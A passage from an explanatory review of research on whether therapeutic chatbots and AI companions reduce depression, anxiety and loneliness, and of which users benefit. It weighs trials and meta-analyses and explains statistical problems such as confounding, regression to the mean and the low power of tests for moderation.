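Other trials match the Kai trial's results more closely for depression than for anxiety. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, combined 29 randomised trials in adults with symptoms. Chatbot users ended 0.55 standard deviations lower than control groups on depression and 0.26 lower on anxiety. At later follow-ups, the benefit for anxiety was no longer significant.

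*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a similar effect on depression (−0.40) but almost none on anxiety (−0.03) in eight trials with 1,161 people. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked only at university students and found a clear effect on anxiety (−0.44), but this result came from four comparisons, one of them the Kai trial. They rate the certainty of this evidence as low.

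*The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* collected earlier reviews and found the same disagreement about anxiety, but many of those reviews covered largely the same trials. Counting the reviews on each side would therefore be a mistake, because several that agree may be based on little more than one set of trials.

Results also vary widely from trial to trial. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, an analysis of 11 trials, estimated that the true effect on depression in a future trial would probably lie between a very large benefit and a moderate harm (−1.50 to 0.58). Differences between users could explain this variation, but so could differences in the software, the length of the programme or what the control group received.

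Researchers have mostly looked for differences between users by comparing whole trials. Gong and colleagues found that the benefit for anxiety varied with the share of women in the trial, and was larger in trials whose participants had psychological or physical symptoms besides depression and anxiety. The second result fits compensation, in which people with more problems gain more. But trials that recruit such people may also use longer programmes or better chatbots, which could explain the larger benefit. Even if trials with more women had larger effects, the men in those trials could have gained the most.

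Age has not reliably predicted who improves. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* found that age did not significantly influence the size of the effect, though there were too few trials of large language model chatbots to say much about them. This research also includes few people over 50.

Hull and colleagues followed individuals, which makes their study of Ash more informative on who improves. They analysed 305 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for ten weeks and sorted them by how their symptoms, activity and social support changed:

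| | Non-responders | Gradual improvers | Rapid improvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 48.2% | 42.3% | 9.5% |
| Average age | 39.2 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Alliance with Ash at week two (12–60) | 42.4 | 45.6 | 53.0 |

Average depression scores fell from 15.5 to 10.2 points, but nearly half of the users barely changed. These non-responders had started with symptoms similar to those of the gradual and rapid improvers, so initial severity did not predict who would improve. Gradual improvers were older and had higher incomes than non-responders, but rapid improvers had lower incomes than gradual improvers, so income does not explain much of the difference in improvement.

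Therapeutic alliance was the clearest predictor of improvement. Hull and colleagues measured it at week two, earlier than the Kai team did, but by then the rapid improvers' average symptoms had already fallen below the clinical threshold, so gratitude may have raised their alliance scores. Among users who spent more time with Ash, responders also improved more than non-responders, but this is partly circular because the researchers defined non-responders by their failure to improve.

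The study had no control group, so it cannot show that Ash caused any of the improvement. The researchers started with 1,808 user records but could analyse only people who had answered at least one follow-up questionnaire, which probably left out many who gave up early. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, collected the data and employs some of the researchers.

The study is still valuable because, unlike the Kai trial, it measured loneliness and social contact. Ash users became less lonely, and the number of times a week they saw someone from outside their household rose from 1.4 to 2.1. A companion that replaced people should have the opposite effect. But recovery from depression can make people go out more, with or without a chatbot. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a two-week pilot study with no control group, well-being rose slightly but loneliness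 did not change significantly.

Neither study tested attachment style, and Shoshani and colleagues write that researchers have rarely examined whether such relational traits moderate the effects of AI treatment. The evidence that anxiously attached people gain more from a therapeutic chatbot therefore comes from a single trial. The evidence that lonelier people gain more comes from the same trial, but it is somewhat stronger because the effect was larger and also appeared in depression and well-being.

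### How therapeutic chatbots differ from companions

It is uncertain how much the findings on therapeutic chatbots apply to AI companions. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes the developers of Dartmouth College's Therabot as saying that nobody has trained or evaluated companion chatbots to treat clinical symptoms. People who used Therabot improved more than those on a waitlist. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that symptoms fell by 51% in users with depression, 31% in those with generalised anxiety and 19% in those with eating disorders. Clinicians monitored the chatbot's replies. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants used it for an average of about six hours over eight weeks, less time than many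 companion users spend in a week or two.

A therapeutic chatbot is designed to serve a goal outside the conversation. When Owen tells a companion app that his friends don't care about him, it can keep him talking about that all night. Kai would be more likely to offer an exercise in which he examines his evidence for that belief. Kai also refuses requests for a diagnosis, and its exercises remind users of the people they can turn to elsewhere. The trial programme ended after 12 weeks, whereas a companion app is meant to continue indefinitely.

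Yet Kai shares several of the features that might make companions harmful. In the HCPLive interview *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani credits Kai's success partly to constant availability, memory of earlier conversations and unprompted check-ins during difficult periods. Anxiously attached students still did better with Kai than on the waitlist, which is evidence that these features do not always feed a user's insecurities. The effect may depend more on how a chatbot uses memory and availability than on whether it has them.

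Users sometimes treat a therapy chatbot as a companion. Wysa is a mental health app that the British health service offers to patients, including some waiting for therapy. According to the University of Sussex's *AI therapy works best when you feel emotionally close to your chatbot*, users commonly called it a friend or companion. They described confiding in it, feeling safe and grateful, and growing closer to it as a result. A company that sells a treatment can therefore end up providing a companion too, with any risk of dependence that brings.

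It is unclear whether therapy chatbots help because of their therapeutic features. Kuta, Novak and colleagues randomly assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or neither (*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*). After three weeks, depression had fallen by similar amounts in both chatbot groups compared with the group given neither (0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations). The therapy chatbot did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, and fewer of its users completed all their sessions (39% against 62%).

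Shao and colleagues similarly found, in two student trials, that MYLO, a chatbot that asks questions to help people solve problems, had no reliable advantage over ELIZA, a much simpler conversational program. All of these trials were small, so a moderate advantage for the therapeutic product could have gone unnoticed.

If talking through one's problems with almost any chatbot helps, companions may provide some of the same benefit. But the ChatGPT users in Kuta's trial had instructions to talk about whatever was bothering them, as if to a therapist, three times a week for at least ten minutes. This gave them a purpose, a schedule and an end date, which the software itself did not provide. Owen had none of these when he installed his companion after the break-up. Researchers could test whether lonely people gain as much from a companion as from Kai by randomly assigning them to one or the other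 and measuring, some months later, how anxious they are and how often they see their friends.

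## Whether the chatbot causes the differences between users

Shoshani and colleagues could attribute the students' different results to Kai because they included a waitlist group for comparison. Most studies of companions don't have one. In those studies, anxious users may end up lonelier than secure users even if the companion affected neither group. Lonelier people may choose to use a companion more, people with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when measured again, and something else can cause both use and loneliness.

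### Differences the chatbot did not cause

Suppose a companion has no effect on anyone's loneliness. Owen scores 40 for loneliness in good weeks and 60 in bad ones, and he uses the app for one hour a day in good weeks and three in bad ones. In his records, each extra hour goes with 10 more points of loneliness. Hannah has bad weeks too, but she phones a friend, and the time she spends with her companion depends on how busy she is at work. A researcher who studied many people like them would find that heavy use goes with loneliness only among anxious people like Owen. In the moderation model, this would produce a positive b₃, just as amplification would. But here loneliness causes the heavier use, and the two groups differ in what they do when they are lonely.

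Drift to the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean, tends to produce the opposite mistake. A loneliness score reflects how lonely a person usually is and also what sort of week they have had. Many people with very high scores are having an unusually bad week, so they will probably score lower next time. People with very low scores tend to rise for the same reason. If the average and the spread stay the same, then:

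expected second score = average + r × (first score − average)

If loneliness scores average 40 both times and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.7, people who first scored 60 will average 54 the next time, and people who first scored 30 will average 33. If researchers had given all of them a companion in the meantime, it would seem to have made the lonely people 6 points less lonely and the others 3 points lonelier, which looks like compensation. The two-week pilot of a wellness chatbot may have had this problem, because the researchers tested whether initial severity affected improvement but had no control group.

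*Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a trial in China in which researchers randomly assigned 120 severely lonely students to either Replika or standard support. Loneliness fell further in the Replika group after one, three and five months. Drift cannot explain this difference because it affects both groups equally. Since all the students were severely lonely, the trial doesn't show whether such students gain more than others.

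A third factor, such as depression, can cause both loneliness and companion use. Suppose Owen becomes depressed. He turns down invitations, which makes him lonelier, and lies awake typing to his companion. Deleting the app would not bring back his friends. Anxiously attached people are more prone to depression, so the link between use and loneliness might appear mainly among them in a survey.

Changes in society can mislead researchers in a similar way. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an analysis of audio recordings from 22 studies, which found that the average number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. If the trend has continued, researchers who followed companion users for several years would find them talking less and could easily blame the app by mistake.

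Researchers can deal with all three problems by randomly assigning people to use a companion or not, but participants would still differ in attachment anxiety before the trial began. If a companion harmed anxious users more than others, the companion would have caused the harm, but attachment anxiety might not explain the difference. Anxious participants might also be younger or have fewer friends, so researchers would need to test those traits too.

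### The four-week ChatGPT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025 version) linked two traits to loneliness at the end of the trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT. The nine conditions combined the three kinds of topic with text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. The trial can show whether voice is worse than text, or personal conversation worse than impersonal. But because every participant used ChatGPT, it can't show whether people would have been less lonely without it.

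People with higher attachment scores were lonelier after four weeks (a coefficient of 0.11), and so were people who tended to avoid their emotions (0.07). Both links are small, and the attachment score is hard to interpret because it doesn't separate anxiety from avoidance. Someone who scored 5 for anxiety and 1 for avoidance would average 3, and so would someone with the reverse scores, although according to attachment theory they would use a companion very differently. The emotional avoidance score doesn't measure avoidant attachment either, since a person can avoid their own feelings without being uncomfortable with closeness.

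These coefficients resemble b₂ in the moderation model, since people with high scores might have been just as lonely after a month without ChatGPT.

Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't fully solve this problem, because no questionnaire measures loneliness perfectly. Imagine a trial in which nobody's underlying loneliness changes. The first and last loneliness scores correlate at only 0.80, since people answer a little differently each time, and attachment scores correlate at 0.36 with loneliness on both occasions. After adjustment for the first loneliness score, the standardised coefficient for attachment is

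(0.36 − 0.36 × 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.36²) ≈ 0.08

The first loneliness score captures only part of people's actual loneliness, and the attachment score supplies some of the rest. Attachment can therefore seem to predict an increase in loneliness that never happened. This could produce links as small as those in the ChatGPT trial. Fang and colleagues themselves raise regression to the mean as a caveat.

In the revised paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effects. The new abstract still links users' characteristics to worse outcomes, but its examples are trust in the chatbot and attraction to it, which were associated with more emotional dependence and problematic use. It doesn't mention attachment or emotional avoidance, so the March figures are weak support for any claim about attachment style. Trust and attraction are also not quite traits in the way attachment style is, because trust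 in a chatbot depends partly on how it has behaved.

404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* repeats another finding from the March version, that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less. The revised abstract still links heavier use to worse outcomes. But participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily five minutes, so this part of the study is as open to selection bias as a survey.

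### A chatbot, a stranger and a journal

Ruo-Ning Li and her colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, text a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

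The researchers instructed the chatbot, Sam, which ran on a small version of GPT-4o, to listen actively and show empathy. Loneliness fell by about 9% among students with a human partner and by about 2% among those who used Sam or kept a journal, 404 Media reports. Students exchanged eight to ten messages a day with either kind of partner, so the Sam group's smaller improvement was not due to chatting less. Without the journal group, the researchers might have credited Sam with the 2% drop, but students who wrote a sentence a day improved as much, perhaps because they were getting used to university.

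*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and that students' bad moods eased right after texting with either. But students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards the human partners, and the researchers suspect that supporting someone else is part of what makes people less lonely. A fellow student can also invite you to a study group. A third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end, while very few of the others kept talking to Sam.

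The human partners had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, which may account for some of their advantage. The experiment also found no sign that two weeks with the chatbot, Sam, made students lonelier on average, since they did no worse than the journal writers.

Neither Petrova nor the university reports a test of attachment style, self-regulation or any other trait, and some students could have benefited while others ended up worse off without Sam's average result showing it. Most participants had rarely felt very lonely before the experiment. Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, told the Association for Psychological Science that chatbots' effect on severely lonely people is an urgent question.

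The severely lonely students in the Chinese Replika trial did benefit. Together, the two experiments seem to show compensation, with lonely students gaining from a chatbot and less lonely ones gaining nothing. But one experiment lasted two weeks and the other five months, they used different chatbots, and one compared the chatbot with a journal while the other compared it with standard support. A trial that gave the same app to both lonely and less lonely students would be much more convincing.

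The three-week trial of companion use, whose hypothesis about vulnerable people did not specify a direction, also found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Participants who wanted more social connection saw more human qualities in the chatbot, and those who saw more human qualities in it reported a greater impact on their relationships. However, the control group had no chatbot to describe, so the researchers could not test the second link by comparing similar people with and without one. Someone who feels that a chatbot has changed their friendships may also be more inclined to describe it as human.

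Dunn and her colleagues have also tested a use much like Hannah's. They asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to the AI about something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation, and the AI's positive tone did not seem to leave them disappointed with how it went.

This is good evidence that rehearsal can cause a benefit like Hannah's, although practising in front of a mirror might have worked just as well. It also suggests that part of the difference between Hannah and Owen comes from what they do with the app. If researchers asked Owen to rehearse a call to a friend, he might make the call too. The published summary gives only the average result, so it doesn't show whether anxious people benefit as much as secure ones.

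### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Two weeks is too short to detect the slow changes that worry critics of companions. Dunigan Folk and Dunn therefore surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people took part and that 26% to 30% of participants in each wave used chatbots socially, including for company and for advice on life decisions.

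People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media that both links were small and about equal. So part of the pattern is selection, in which more isolated people turn to chatbots more.

Because both links are small, any feedback loop between isolation and chatbot use would be weak. If each link were 0.1 standard deviations, an increase of one standard deviation in isolation would lead to 0.1 more chatbot use, which would lead to 0.01 (0.1 × 0.1) more isolation eight months later. Folk says the result suggests a feedback loop but advises against calling it a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could be making them both lonelier and more interested in chatbots.

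Folk and Dunn found that chatbot use predicted later loneliness only when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. Dunn's explanation is that feeling connected is part of a person's stable self-image, which a few months of chatting should not change much.

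Another possibility is that a single question measures earlier isolation less accurately than a broader, more stable measure would. As in the example with attachment scores, the adjustment would then miss some of people's original loneliness, and chatbot use would seem to predict an increase that had not occurred. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*

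They did rule out some third factors by asking about major events such as moving house, a break-up or becoming a parent. People felt less socially connected after a break-up, but they did not use chatbots more. Owen's turn to a companion after his break-up may therefore be less typical than it sounds. Questions about major events could still miss smaller problems, such as a drawn-out quarrel with a friend or a month of poor sleep.

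Only 979 of the 2,149 participants (46%) completed all four surveys. The study would overstate the harm if people who were happy with their chatbot dropped out, and could understate it if the loneliest people did.

Neither Hedrih nor the paper's abstract mentions any test of whether the links differed by attachment style or self-regulation. But a companion can widen the gap between users even if it affects everyone in the same way. Suppose each daily hour of use adds 2 points to anyone's loneliness. If Owen uses the app for three hours a day and Hannah for half an hour, he becomes 6 points lonelier and she becomes 1 point lonelier. The gap grows by 5 points even though b₃ is zero. Here the trait matters because it affects how much people use the companion, and a researcher who tested only for moderation would miss that effect.

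A shorter study of students suggests that a chatbot can reduce loneliness in one way while increasing it in another. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second of three surveys were less lonely at the third. But students who felt more supported also later became more anxious about social interaction, and more anxious students became lonelier. Owen might feel less alone because his companion answers, but grow more nervous about people because he sees less of them.

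The researchers also tried a model that separates lasting differences between people from changes within each person, but it did not produce a stable solution. A lasting trait such as shyness might therefore explain some of these links. For example, shy students may rely on chatbots and feel nervous around people for years without either causing the other.

### Matched Reddit users

Where researchers cannot assign people to a companion, they can look for non-users who resemble the users. Yunhao Yuan and colleagues did this with Reddit posts. They matched people who had taken up AI companions with similar people who had not, and compared how the language of each group changed:

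estimated effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

Suppose users wrote about loneliness in 10 of every 1,000 posts before they started using an AI companion and in 14 afterwards, while the rate for matched non-users rose from 10 to 12. The estimated effect of the companion is an increase of 2 posts per 1,000, because the users' rate would probably have risen by the other 2 anyway.

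Companion users came to express more emotion and grief and to write more about other people, but their language also contained more signs of loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

This design handles drift and trends that affect everyone fairly well, since the matched non-users go through both. It gives better evidence than comparing users with unmatched non-users. But researchers can match people only on what they can observe. If Owen never mentions his break-up on Reddit, they may match him with someone whose posts look similar but whose relationship is fine. His loneliness would then rise because of the break-up, but the researchers would attribute the rise to the companion.

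Posts are also an indirect measure of feelings. Someone who has learned to express feelings by talking to a companion may write about loneliness more often without being lonelier. People who post about their companions may also differ from the many users who don't.

The study provides even less evidence about attachment or self-control, because Reddit users don't complete questionnaires on these traits before installing an app. Researchers could estimate the traits from earlier posts, but a person who writes anxiously about a partner after an argument may not be anxiously attached. Researchers could check the attachment estimates by asking a smaller group of volunteers for both their posts and their ECR-R scores.

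### Why trials rarely detect moderation

A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems, but it would have to be very large to show that a companion affects anxious and secure users differently. Suppose a trial has N participants, half of them with a companion and half without, and half of each group scores high on attachment anxiety. Let σ be the standard deviation of loneliness within each group. The average effect is the difference between two groups of N/2 people, and its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is:

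√(σ² ÷ (N/2) + σ² ÷ (N/2)) = 2σ ÷ √N

The interaction is the companion's effect among anxious people minus its effect among the others. Calculating it involves four groups of N/4 people, and chance errors from all four add up:

√(4 × σ² ÷ (N/4)) = 4σ ÷ √N

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice that of the average effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect requires four times the sample. If the interaction is half as large, the standard error has to be halved again, which requires 16 times the original sample.

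If a companion lowered loneliness by 5 points among secure users and 3 among anxious ones, the average effect would be 4 points and the interaction, the difference between the groups, would be 2. An interaction of that size would matter in practice, but a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have only about an 11% chance of detecting the interaction.

The next table uses these formulas to show the smallest effect, in standard deviations, that each comparison in the two trials would have an 80% chance of detecting. The calculations assume equal-sized groups and a trait that splits participants evenly.

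| Comparison | People compared | Average effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and journal, student experiment | About 197 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Personal and non-personal topics, ChatGPT trial | About 654 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Any two of the nine conditions, ChatGPT trial | About 218 | 0.38 | 0.76 |

An interaction of 0.80 would mean that Sam made one half of the students 0.4 standard deviations less lonely and the other half 0.4 lonelier. Few psychological treatments have effects that differ that much between people. To detect an interaction of 0.20, which is half the smallest average effect in the table's first row, the researchers would have needed about 3,100 students in those two groups. The equivalent number for the comparison of topics in the ChatGPT trial is about 10,500 people.

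These figures are somewhat pessimistic because researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start. If first and last loneliness scores correlate at 0.7, the smallest detectable effects shrink by almost 30%, and Sam's 0.80 becomes 0.57. But the adjustment improves the estimate of the average effect just as much, so the ratio of 16 doesn't change.

About 99 students were paired to text each other for two weeks. Partners influence each other's loneliness, so these students provide less information than the same number of students who each had a separate experience.

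Studies without random assignment also need large samples. In the 12-month study, little more than a quarter of participants used chatbots socially at any one time. If 28% of people are users, comparing them with non-users takes about a quarter more participants than if the two groups were the same size, both for average effects and for interactions. The extra participants would not remove the bias from people choosing whether to use chatbots.

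A non-significant interaction in trials of this size is therefore weak evidence that a trait makes no difference. The same is true of the relationship-seeking experiment. The Kai trial found a difference by attachment anxiety half as large as the average effect, but only because the average effect was unusually clear, at roughly 11 times its standard error.

Small trials can also exaggerate the effects they find. In a trial of 197 people, an estimated interaction has to reach about 0.56 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. If the true value is 0.20, any significant result in the right direction will be at least 2.8 times the true value. A company that planned its safeguards around such an estimate would greatly overestimate their benefit.

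Researchers could use fewer participants by recruiting only people with very high or very low attachment anxiety. If the companion's effect changes steadily with anxiety, comparing people 1.5 standard deviations above and below the average, instead of 1, would make the difference between the groups 1.5 times as large. The study would then need about 1,400 participants instead of 3,100.

Only about 13% of people score that far from the average, so the researchers would have to screen roughly 10,000 people. But a short questionnaire costs much less than months in a trial, and many people could fill it in online. The selected participants' attachment scores would also drift towards the average, so it would be wise to measure attachment twice before anyone opens the app.
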